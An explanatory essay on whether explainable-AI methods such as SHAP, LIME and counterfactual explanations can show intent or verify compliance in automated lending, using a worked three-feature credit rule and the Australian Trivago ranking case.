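# Whether explanations of AI decisions can establish intent or verify compliance

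## What caused a decision, why it was made, and whether it was allowed

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. Each model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past cases, and many are too large for anyone to follow from input to output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make their results understandable. For a refused loan, XAI software can report which inputs most influenced the result or what change would have led to approval. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the field's aim to a burst of work on expert systems more than thirty years earlier.

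Much of the demand for explanations comes from engineers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey which found that organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. Regulators, courts and decision subjects (the people the decisions are about) tend instead to want to know whether a lender meant to exclude someone, or to see proof that it followed the law and its own rules.

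A single refusal raises three questions that people conflate in everyday speech: which inputs affected the output, for what reason someone acted, and whether the decision complied with the rules that applied to it. A correct answer to one may not answer the others.

### Causes, reasons and justifications

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, and that fact counts in favour of it regardless of who votes for it or what they want. Philosophers call this kind of fact a normative reason. If there is no stronger reason against the tax, it is justified.

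Some members of the government, however, own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and they may support the tax because of those shares. An agent's motivating reason is the consideration the agent acts on. It can be the same as the normative reason, as when a minister backs the tax to reduce obesity, but it doesn't have to be.

To extend the encyclopedia's example, suppose the bill passed by a single vote because one opponent missed her train. The missed train helped cause the tax, but it was nobody's reason for passing it. And if parliament's rules require members with a financial interest to abstain, the shareholders who voted broke a rule, even if the tax is good for children.

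The missed train is part of a causal explanation of why the bill passed. Miller adopts the philosopher David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. Under the usual counterfactual test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. If the opponent had caught her train, the bill would have failed. The test has to be modified when several causes were each sufficient, because removing any one of them would not change the result. People also rarely want the whole history. Miller argues that they ask why one thing happened instead of another, and expect one or two causes relevant to that contrast.

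The causes of an event need not include anyone's purpose. Miller borrows an example from Daniel Dennett, who split "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, and their roundness serves no purpose, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to roll. Both questions can be asked about a refused loan, but "what for?" has an answer only if someone or something involved had aims. The people who built or run the system have aims, but whether the system itself does depends partly on how one defines intention.

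Finding a good reason for an act does not settle why the agent did it, because a person can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. Donald Davidson made this point in 1963, in a passage quoted at length in Speaks (2004), *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. A lender, for example, can have an excellent ground for refusing an application but refuse it on another ground. Davidson thought that a person acts for a reason only when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, causes the action. Jonathan Dancy and others reject the idea that reasons are states of mind. On their view, the minister's reason is a fact about children's health, and her belief in that fact only enables it to motivate her. They disagree with Davidson about what kind of thing a motivating reason is, but his observation holds on either view.

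Justification also differs from excuse, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to J. L. Austin. Someone who justifies an act claims it was right, while someone who excuses it admits it was wrong but pleads something such as ignorance. A lender that did not know what its software was doing may have an excuse for wrongly refusing a loan, but its ignorance does not justify the refusal.

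AI researchers use these words less strictly. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that the field has not agreed on definitions, and quotes a survey in which a justification explains why a decision is good and may or may not explain how it was made. Górski (2026) bases a legal argument on this distinction in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. He observes that the parties to a case expect a judge to give facts, legal provisions and an argument connecting them, not a record of her neurons firing. He thinks a borrower who is refused a loan should get the same. This may well be more useful to the borrower than a table of weights, but it is weak evidence of motive, because a lender can write a sound legal argument afterwards whatever led to the refusal.

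### Explanations computed after the fact

Most explanation software addresses what caused a decision, one decision at a time. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) describe this process formally in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A decision function *f* takes a list of numbers *x* that describes a person (age, income and often dozens or hundreds of other features) and returns a decision *y* = *f*(*x*). A second program receives *x* and *y* and returns an explanation *E*(*x*, *y*). This program can query *f* and sometimes has access to the training data.

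An explanation of this kind is post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes it after the model produces an output, without changing the model. It is usually also local, so it explains only one output for one input. Bordt and colleagues attribute this restriction to the lack of a general method for summarising the entire behaviour of a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow. Such a summary could also mislead an individual. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight in the model overall, but credit history may have decided the particular case.

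Local explanations come in two main forms. Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output, often using Shapley values, a formula from game theory. It might show, for example, that Mr Smith's low income was relevant to the refusal of his loan. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as that Mr Smith would have got the loan if his income had been 10,000 euros higher.

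What should a reader be able to learn from either? Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, propose that an explanation should let an observer tell how far a particular input determined or influenced the output. It should therefore answer at least one of these:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
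- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or different-looking cases the same one?

All of this concerns inputs and outputs. The same paper notes that people also ask human decision-makers whether a conclusion was accidental or intentional, which nothing on its list covers. Explaining the role of inputs also does not justify a decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that the widely used attribution tools LIME and SHAP can show what a feature contributed to an output, but that this contribution is not by itself a legal or ethical justification.

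The alternative to explaining a black box is to use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that a separate explanation can never fully match what the model computes, because an explanation that did could replace the model. She wanted readable models for high-stakes decisions instead, and argued that they need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, structured features.

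The evidence on accuracy since then is mixed. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes large pretrained models for tabular data that are opaque but often outperform gradient-boosted trees, an established method for such data. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. In its developers' own tests, it matched black-box models on some datasets and fell behind one on another. A lender can no longer assume that an interpretable model will be as accurate as an opaque one, and should probably test both.

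Rudin's point about faithfulness does not depend on benchmarks, but it applies most strongly to explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A statement about a single output can be exactly true, but that is not enough to verify compliance.

### A lender, a policy and two applicants

Take a lender whose rule is short enough to check by hand. It looks at three features of an application: whether the income is sufficient, whether the credit history is long, and whether the address lies in a certain district A. It approves if and only if

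income is sufficient AND (credit history is long OR the address lies outside district A).

The lender also has a policy, which is a rule limiting how it may decide. Its policy is that the district must never change an outcome. A lender might adopt this because an address can be a proxy, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about a forbidden one. For example, a district can carry information about ethnicity.

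Three yes-or-no features make eight possible applications, and the table gives the result for each.

| Income | Credit history | Address outside district A | Address in district A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Long | Approve | Approve |
| Sufficient | Short | Approve | Refuse |
| Insufficient | Long | Refuse | Refuse |
| Insufficient | Short | Refuse | Refuse |

The first applicant has insufficient income, a long credit history and an address in district A. The rule requires sufficient income, so the lender refuses. If the applicant lived in another district and nothing else changed, the lender would still refuse, so the district made no difference. If the applicant instead had sufficient income, the lender would approve, because the long credit history satisfies the part of the rule in brackets. The explanation "Your income was insufficient" is therefore true and omits nothing that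 affected the result.

The second applicant has sufficient income, a short credit history and an address in district A. The income passes. The part in brackets fails, since the history is not long and the address is not outside the district, and the lender refuses. Move this applicant out of district A, again with everything else unchanged, and the lender approves. The district decided the case, in the sense that a different address alone would have reversed it. (A long credit history would have reversed it too.)

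Computer scientists have precise terms for what these checks show. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a local sufficient reason as a set of features that, when held at their actual values, keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take. The smallest such set for the first refusal contains only income. For the second, it contains credit history and district, because a short history in district A leads to refusal at any income. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to alter the output. The smallest one for the first refusal is again income, while for the second it is either district or credit history alone. The district therefore appears in the minimal reasons only for the second refusal.

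The lender has therefore breached its policy, but the first applicant cannot discover this from the explanation of the first refusal. That explanation is clear and faithful, and a better explanation tool would not improve it, because the breach lies in how the rule treats someone else. To comply, the lender must follow the policy in every case it covers, and here the district changes the outcome in one of the table's four rows. If few applicants have both a sufficient income and a short history, nearly every refused resident of district A could receive a true explanation in which the district plays no part.

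An honest and full explanation of the second refusal is enough to prove the breach. Comparing similar cases, along the lines of a question Doshi-Velez and colleagues ask, would also expose it. An applicant with the same income and the same short history who lives just across the district boundary gets the loan. The lender might reply that residents of district A with short histories repay less often. If true, that would count in favour of the refusal and begin to justify it. The refusal would still breach the policy, which makes no exception for using the district when doing so is profitable.

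This rule is also about as readable as a model can be. Anyone who has the full rule can find the breach in a minute, which is an advantage over a black-box model that comes with an explanation. But the full rule doesn't show how the district came to be included. A manager may have wanted fewer customers from district A, or a learning algorithm may have picked up the pattern from old repayment records without anyone noticing. The table would be the same in both cases, and so would any explanation that software could compute from it.

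## Feature attribution: how inputs are credited with an output

The lender's rule has only three features, so anyone can see what decided a refusal by reading the table. A model with two hundred features is too large to check this way, so people usually use feature attribution instead. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

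### How SHAP works

The calculation starts from a value function, *v*(*S*), formally defined in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). *S* is the set of features that the program fixes at the applicant's own values, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output while the other features vary. This is the average over everybody if the program fixes no features, and the applicant's own result if it fixes all of them.

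In the lender example, an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. If each feature is an independent fair coin flip, the eight possible applications are equally likely. Three of them are approved, so the average output is 0.375. The first applicant (insufficient income, long history, address in district A) got 0, and SHAP divides the difference, −0.375, among the three features.

It does so by revealing the features one at a time. Suppose the program reveals the district first. One of the four possible applications from district A succeeds, so the average falls from 0.375 to 0.25 and the district contributes −0.125. The program reveals the long credit history next. Half of the district's applications with a long history succeed, so the average rises to 0.5 and the history contributes +0.25. Finally, the insufficient income brings the average down to 0 and contributes −0.5.

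The amounts depend on the order. If income comes first, the average drops to 0 and the other two features change nothing. There is no reason to prefer one order, so SHAP takes each feature's mean amount over all six orders.

| Order of revealing | Income | History | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, history, district | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, district, history | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| History, income, district | −0.5 | +0.125 | 0 |
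| History, district, income | −0.5 | +0.125 | 0 |
| District, income, history | −0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| District, history, income | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| **Mean** | **−0.417** | **+0.083** | **−0.042** |

The same steps for the second applicant (sufficient income, short history, address in district A) give +0.208 for income, −0.292 for history and −0.292 for the district. The shares again add up to −0.375.

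For a model with *d* features, the general formula for the share of feature *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *j*. The second bracket is the change in the average when the program reveals *j* after the features in *S*. The first is the proportion of all orders in which exactly those features come before *j*. Thirty features already have more than a billion subsets, so in practice software usually estimates the sum from a sample or exploits the structure of the model.

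The district gets a small share of the first refusal, −0.042, although the lender would have refused this applicant at any address. This share comes from the two orders that start with the district. At that point the income is still unknown, so the average includes people with sufficient income, and the district matters for some of them. A SHAP value therefore measures how much a feature moves an average over partly described applicants, not whether the feature made a difference to the person who received the explanation. The first applicant's credit history got a positive share in the same way, although it did not help.

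The district's contribution of −0.042 does give some information about other people. A feature that never changes any outcome would contribute exactly 0 in every order of this calculation, so a nonzero value is a sign that the district changes the result for someone. The statement "Your income was insufficient" did not indicate this. But a notice that lists only the largest contributions would also omit the district.

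In trained models, too, a feature can score high without making a real difference to the output. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, took three standard datasets on income and credit, let a program change only selected features, and counted how often it could reverse the model's output. The features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest were often neither necessary for the prediction nor sufficient to preserve it. On two of the datasets, the program found more reversals by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. This is partly because there are more features outside the top three, but the program also found reversals easily when it held a top-ranked feature fixed.

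### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, takes random samples near the input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The coefficients of that formula are the attributions, and they depend on what counts as near. If only the first applicant's original application and the three that differ from it in one feature count, income gets a coefficient of 1 and the other two features get 0, which matches what decided the case. If all eight applications count equally, income gets 0.75, while a long history and an address outside district A get 0.25 each. The first and second applicants then receive identical coefficients.

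Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, suits models such as neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with the input. The user picks a baseline input, such as an all-black image. The program moves in small steps along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and records at each step how steeply the output changes with each feature. For each feature, it averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the feature's total change from the baseline. The result is that feature's share of the credit, and the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline.

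### What the applicant is compared with

All these numbers depend on a comparison that someone has to choose. The SHAP calculation above compared each applicant with all eight applications, weighted equally. Engineers can also use a single reference applicant, whose details stand in for every feature the program has not yet revealed. The next table shows the district's share when the reference is one of the three kinds of applicant the lender approves.

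| Comparison | District's share, first refusal | District's share, second refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All eight applications equally | −0.042 | −0.292 |
| Sufficient income, long history, outside district A | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sufficient income, short history, outside district A | −0.333 | −1 |
| Sufficient income, long history, in district A | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the district gets zero attribution for the second refusal, even though moving the applicant out of district A would have reversed it. The reference applicant also lives in district A, so the two differ only in credit history, which therefore gets the whole −1. The attribution is correct for this comparison, since a neighbour with a long credit history would have got the loan. A lender could choose this reference to hide the district's role, but an honest lender might also choose it because comparing neighbours seems fair.

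When features are correlated, the analyst must also choose how to average over the unrevealed ones. Marginal averaging draws them from the whole population, regardless of the revealed values. Conditional averaging draws them only from people who share the revealed values. The two methods give the same answer for independent coins, but applicants' features are rarely independent, and a proxy is by definition not independent of the feature it stands in for.

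Suppose the application form also records whether someone belongs to a certain ethnic group, and the lender's rule ignores the answer. Suppose too that everyone in district A belongs to the group and nobody elsewhere does. With marginal averaging, ethnicity gets a share of 0 in the second refusal, because revealing it never moves the average, and the district keeps its −0.292. With conditional averaging, revealing ethnicity gives away the district as well. Whichever of the two comes first then takes the credit and leaves nothing for the other, so the district and ethnicity end up with −0.115 each. (The short credit history now gets −0.323 and the income +0.177.)

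A regulator could misread either result. The 0 correctly shows that the rule does not use ethnicity as an input, but the district still counts against every member of the group. The −0.115 reflects that connection, but it is not evidence that the lender put ethnicity into its formula. Marginal averaging better shows which inputs a model uses, while conditional averaging better shows what information its decisions carry. An attribution is close to worthless as evidence about a proxy unless the kind of averaging is specified.

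### Disagreement, and the limits of attribution

With so many choices involved, different methods often give different answers about the same prediction. Mothilal and Tan examined a model that used more than 200 features to predict whether a hospital would admit a patient. They found that LIME gave the most importance to the patient's main complaint and SHAP to demographic features, while a method based on counterfactuals favoured the measurements taken at triage. An analyst could have concluded that the model relied on symptoms or on demographics, depending on the method used. LIME's ranking was also odd, because changing the feature it ranked third reversed the prediction in more ways than changing the one it ranked first.

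Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that popular methods often contradicted one another, which they called "the disagreement problem". They also found that data scientists often resolved the contradictions by ad hoc rules of thumb. In 2025, Günther and colleagues still listed widely different results and sensitivity to parameter settings among the known defects of local explanation methods.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods answer different questions. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that someone who uses methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients to infer how a model behaves near an input may do no better than guessing at random. The theorem applies to any method that is both complete and linear, as these two are. Complete means that the shares add up to the difference between the output and its baseline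 average, and linear means that the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

A model with one feature is enough to see why. Suppose a credit score depends only on income, the average score is 50 and the applicant's score is 60. Completeness requires income's share to be +10. If the score climbs steadily with income, a small pay rise would increase this applicant's score. If the score dips just above the applicant's income, the same pay rise would lower it. The share is +10 in both cases, so the applicant can't use it to work out whether a pay rise would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

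This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that attributions mislead about most models that lenders train, and it no longer applies when the model is known to be simple. Günther and colleagues' theorem on when an explanation narrows down what the model could be also makes an exception for sufficiently simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that, for a definite question, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs and looking at its outputs can work better than attribution.

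For linear and additive models, the methods do what their users hope. Günther and colleagues cite proofs that SHAP recovers the terms of an additive model, which is a sum of separate functions of single features, and that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model. With marginal averaging, revealing a feature of an additive model shifts the average by the same amount regardless of which features were revealed earlier, so the order does not matter.

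The lender can use this by writing its rule as a scorecard: 50 points for sufficient income, 30 for a long history and 20 for an address outside district A, with approval from 70 points. It gives the same decision as the original rule in all eight cases. The score is additive, although the yes-or-no decision is not. If SHAP explains the score instead of the decision, every resident of district A gets −10 for the address, because they receive none of the 20 points and the average applicant receives 10. This includes the first applicant, whose earlier explanation had put the district at −0.042 and who now learns exactly what the lender deducts for it.

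For this kind of model, a single honestly computed attribution can reveal that a lender uses a feature it claims not to use. But it doesn't prove that this lender breached its policy, which forbids the district from changing an outcome. If the lender raised the cut-off from 70 points to 80, it would approve only people with both a sufficient income and a long history. The district would then no longer change any decision, even though its attribution would still be −10.

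### Two attributions in the Trivago case

An Australian court has dealt with conflicting attributions for a commercial ranking. Trivago runs a website that compares hotel prices, and its television advertisements told viewers they could find their "ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the site displayed one offer in large green type. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee, the cost per click, when a consumer clicked on their offer. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleged that Trivago presented the green offer as the cheapest or otherwise the most attractive, but chose it mainly based on the fee.

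The Federal Court of Australia's liability judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), describes how Trivago's algorithm calculated a composite score for every offer from inputs that included the price and the fee. The offer with the highest score took the green position. Two computer science experts, Victor Bajanov for the ACCC and Harvard professor David Parkes for Trivago, analysed data for three dates and four cities.

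Bajanov first reverse-engineered the algorithm and found that price had the most influence on the composite score. But he thought influence on the score was the wrong thing to measure, because most offers never come close to winning. He compared this to a 100-metre race, where age may explain a lot about how fast people in a group run but much less about which of the fastest few wins. So he trained a separate machine-learning model to predict which offer would win, and used it to calculate the relative importance of each input. The fee accounted for between 52.9% and 59.2% of the total, depending on the date, and the price for no more than 1%.

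Parkes called the use of this predictive model "critically flawed". He had the algorithm's actual weights and varied the inputs to see how the winning offer changed. By his figures, price was the most important factor, at 45.5% to 60.0%, and the fee was second, at 33.8% to 44.8%.

Neither expert disputed how the other had carried out the analysis, and they agreed that each method was valid for its own question. Bajanov's method addressed which differences among the actual offers explained the outcomes, while Parkes's addressed what would happen if the inputs changed. Parkes illustrated the difference with apartments in his neighbourhood, which all rent for about the same price because nobody would visit one that cost much more. A study of which apartments people choose would find that natural light matters far more than price, even though the rents are alike because price matters. Similarly,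 a feature that doesn't vary within the comparison gets no credit, however much it matters. The district disappeared from the explanation of the second refusal because the reference applicant also lived in district A.

Justice Moshinsky found it unnecessary to choose between the methods and left open which expert's ranking of the factors to prefer. He wrote that both answers could help him and that even on Parkes's figures the fee was a very significant factor. The ACCC's press release, *trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*, went further, quoting the agency's chair as saying that the rankings were "based primarily" on what booking sites would pay.

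Some of the most damaging evidence was the experts' agreed finding that in 66.8% of listings a more expensive offer had taken the green position ahead of a cheaper one. The difference was often small, and it exceeded a tenth of the price in only about 12% of listings. But the experts also agreed that when a more expensive offer beat the cheapest, a difference in the fee explained the result more than any other factor did.

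Trivago also tried to show that the fee was a proxy for quality. Parkes compared 85 pairs of offers, found that the green ones more often came with extras such as free cancellation or breakfast, and inferred that booking sites bid more for better offers. The Federal Court of Australia did not accept this. The algorithm used no information about such extras, neither expert could see how booking sites set their bids, and Parkes had not put a value on the extras. The extras might have justified ranking an offer higher, but Trivago had not shown that its ranking reflected them.

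The ACCC did not have to prove that Trivago meant to mislead anyone, or that any particular consumer had been deceived. The judge treated the legal test as objective and asked whether an ordinary or reasonable consumer was likely to be led into error. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). They explained that the expert evidence was relevant to how the website computed its content and whether that content was accurate, but not to whether Trivago had made the alleged claims.

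The court considered Trivago's state of mind only when it set the penalty. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), Justice Moshinsky ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million. He found that it had designed its website and advertising intentionally, "in the sense of not accidental", and that the algorithm's design was also intentional. He did not decide the ACCC's further claims about what Trivago had in mind, and doubted that there was enough evidence for them. He also could not conclude whether senior management was involved, as Trivago had called none of its officers or employees as witnesses at the trial on liability. The experts' percentages could not replace that testimony because they measured how much the fee affected the ranking, which would have been the same whatever the managers believed about how consumers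 would understand it.

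## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the outcome

In the Trivago case, David Parkes varied the inputs to the ranking algorithm and checked whether a different offer won. A counterfactual explanation applies the same idea to a decision about one person, by naming a change that would have reversed it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that organisations give people these explanations to help them understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again. The explanations are attractive because they can be given without anyone having to explain how the model works internally.

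### How a program finds a counterfactual

The program looks for the input closest to the applicant's own that produces a different output. Let *x* be the applicant's data, *f* the model, *y*′ the output the applicant wanted and *x*′ the altered data. The program leaves the model as it is and varies *x*′ to make this sum as small as possible:

λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term is the squared gap between the output for the altered data and the output the applicant wanted. The second is the distance between the altered data and the real data. Leaving the data alone would make the distance zero but would not change the decision, so the number λ sets how much weight the first term gets. The program repeats the search with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because the search can get stuck on a solution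 that is better than those near it but not the best overall. The different solutions it finds can serve as alternative counterfactuals for the same decision.

The result depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Dollars of income and years of employment have no common scale, so Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature *k* by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

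*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*(*k*) − *x*′(*k*)| / MAD(*k*)

Suppose a lender has data on five people with incomes of $20,000, $25,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $60,000. The median is $30,000. The incomes differ from it by $10,000, $5,000, $0, $10,000 and $30,000, and the median of these differences, $10,000, is the MAD. If the same people have been in their jobs for 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 years, the MAD for employment is two years. A raise of $10,000 then counts as the same distance as two more years in the job. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to read.

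Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they asked what would have produced an average prediction. Their first attempt used plain squared distance. It tended to change the grade average, because that has a small numerical range, and gave one student an impossible average of −1.6. It also assigned fractional values to race, which the data record only as 0 or 1. They then allowed only those two values for race and switched to the MAD distance. For one black student, the new counterfactual raised the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and changed race to white.

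This counterfactual showed that the network had learned a bias against black students. If race had made no difference, the program would have returned the smaller change of raising the exam score alone. But the counterfactuals for the white students changed only their exam scores, even though the same network had made their predictions. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

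### Several true answers for one refusal

The lender from the earlier sections, whose policy is that an applicant's district must never change an outcome, has the same problem. Only a sufficient income would have reversed the first applicant's refusal, but the second applicant would have got the loan with either a long credit history or an address outside district A.

Suppose the lender writes to the second applicant, "You would have got the loan with a longer credit history." This is true and decent advice, but it doesn't mention the breach.

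The distance formula doesn't settle which of the two changes the program should return. If exactly half of all applicants have a long history and half live in district A, both features have a MAD of 0.5 and the two changes are equally far away. If more than half of the applicants share the same value for a yes-or-no feature, its MAD is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so an engineer has to pick the weight. The engineer might reasonably decide that moving house is harder than building a credit history and give the district a higher weight. No refused applicant would then receive a counterfactual that includes the district, because a longer history would also work in every case where a different address would. The lender could send a true explanation with every refusal and never disclose the breach, even if nobody meant to hide it.

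Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that any method that looks for the easiest features to change can hide that a decision depended largely on something like race. It can also leave people believing that the result was within their control.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that an applicant should be able to rely on a counterfactual that isn't the nearest one. In their example, a job applicant named Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, which the program counts as the smallest change, but he would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that he can use the second fact to demand a review, since what counts as the smallest change depends on a questionable measure of similarity. This seems right, because a ban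 on using race would mean little if an employer could escape it by pointing to a smaller change.

Checking each forbidden feature separately can miss discrimination. Huang and Grote point out that a rejected black woman might also have been rejected as a white woman or as a black man, but accepted as a white man. For ten forbidden yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

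### What the advice takes for granted

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a model's inputs, but people can't edit those inputs directly. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who could get credit with a higher income. That counterfactual assumes everything else stays the same, but the lender's model also counts the time he has spent in his current job. If he moves to a better-paid job, that time goes back to zero, and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise instead, both numbers go up, and a smaller raise than the explanation suggested may be enough.

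The common scale is another assumption. In the example with five people, one year in a job counted the same as $5,000 of income. A competing lender with different data might equate it with $10,000, and the two lenders could then give the same person different advice. Neither figure measures how hard it would be for that person to wait a year or earn an extra $5,000.

The advice also doesn't account for the rest of the applicant's life. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance would probably be foolish to stay just because a lender favors long employment.

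Finally, Barocas and colleagues list three properties that the model itself may lack:

- **Stability.** Lenders regularly retrain their models, so an applicant may do everything the explanation suggested and find that the requirements have changed. Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise and require the lender to honour it.
- **Monotonicity**, meaning that more of a good thing never hurts. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, in which case an applicant who overshoots the target is refused again.
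- **A yes-or-no outcome.** Loans come with interest rates. A change that would get someone an expensive loan may not help her get a cheap one.

Most of these problems make the explanation unreliable as advice but don't make it false. If an extra $5,000 would have changed last month's decision, that remains true after the lender retrains the model. An applicant planning her next application should worry about all of these problems, but she can ignore many of them if she only wants to show that last month's decision was wrong.

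### Recourse and contestability

Recourse means changing something to get a different decision next time, while contestability is the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that researchers have studied recourse extensively but neglected contestability, partly because nobody had defined it precisely. A person who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was correct, while a person who contests it believes it was wrong. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes a cooperative lender, but a lender facing a challenge may prefer that the applicant never finds the error.

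The two goals usually need different counterfactuals. Recourse depends on features that people can change, but they can't change many of the features that a decision-maker must not use, such as race. The second applicant's district is unusual because she could move, though she would then be adapting to a rule that the lender was not supposed to have.

What would make a decision wrong? Freiesleben and colleagues answer by the lender's own standards. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so they call a decision normatively correct if it approves someone who will repay or refuses someone who won't. ("Normatively" refers here to the lender's own principles, and does not imply that these are morally justified.)

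Nobody can observe future repayment, so the lender must rely on a probability. It chooses a threshold τ, say 80%, and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is higher. A decision is epistemically correct if it approves when *p*(*x*) > τ and refuses otherwise, where *p*(*x*) is the true probability of repayment for people with features *x*. If an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying loses her job and defaults, approving her was normatively incorrect but epistemically correct.

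In practice, the lender has only a model's estimate of the probability *p* and the data it has on file for *x*, and either can be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of challenge, from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What the applicant shows | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudged whether she would repay | Evidence the lender did not consider |
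| Epistemic contestability | The decision was not the one her features warrant | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some similar case wrongly | A counterfactual, or a rule extracted from the model, that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some similar case | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

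Only the top two levels give the lender enough grounds to reverse the decision. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the explanation methods they examined reach only the bottom two, even when people combine the methods with common sense.

### Why a strange explanation does not prove a wrong decision

Selbst and Barocas took a more hopeful view in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). As Freiesleben and colleagues summarise it, people can compare an explanation with what they know about the world, and a conflict between the two can reveal an error in the model and give people grounds for a challenge.

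Freiesleben and colleagues produced a conflict of this kind. They trained a decision tree on a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, computed counterfactuals for the rejected applicants and picked the counterfactual closest to its original application. That applicant had asked for a loan of 1,344 and would have been approved if they had asked for 1,382. Such a small difference should hardly matter, and if it did, asking for more money should make approval less likely.

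If the two requests deserve the same decision, the model made a mistake in one case, because it decided them differently. The mistake could be the hypothetical approval rather than the refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues show this with a lender that uses a single feature, a number *x* between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is *x*, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model estimates the probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. For an applicant at 0.2, it estimates 0.4, and the lender correctly refuses. At 0.26 it would estimate 0.52, and the lender would wrongly approve, because the true probability is only 0.26. The applicant at 0.2 can truthfully complain that someone almost identical would have got the loan, but if the lender fixed its model, it would refuse them both.

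A LIME explanation can prove even less. For an applicant at 0.6 in the same example, LIME would show that a higher *x* lowers the estimated probability, when a higher *x* actually raises the true probability. Yet the model correctly approves this applicant and everyone within 0.1 of her, even though its probabilities are wrong.

The intuitions may also be mistaken. Two applicants can differ only in that one is 17 and the other 18, yet a lender has a good legal reason to treat them differently.

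This argument is logically sound, but the German example probably makes such oddities look more common than they are. Freiesleben and colleagues did not limit the tree's depth, and it classified only 68% of the test cases correctly. Since 70% of the applicants in the dataset were good risks, approving everybody would have been slightly more accurate.

Selbst and Barocas's view also seems stronger if a challenge has a more modest aim. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to overturn a decision from evidence sufficient to trigger a review, and they require only the latter for contestability. By that standard, the German applicant has a good case. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point, but call it a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere. That seems too dismissive when the error lies this close to the applicant's own request,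 and a human reviewer should at least look at the case.

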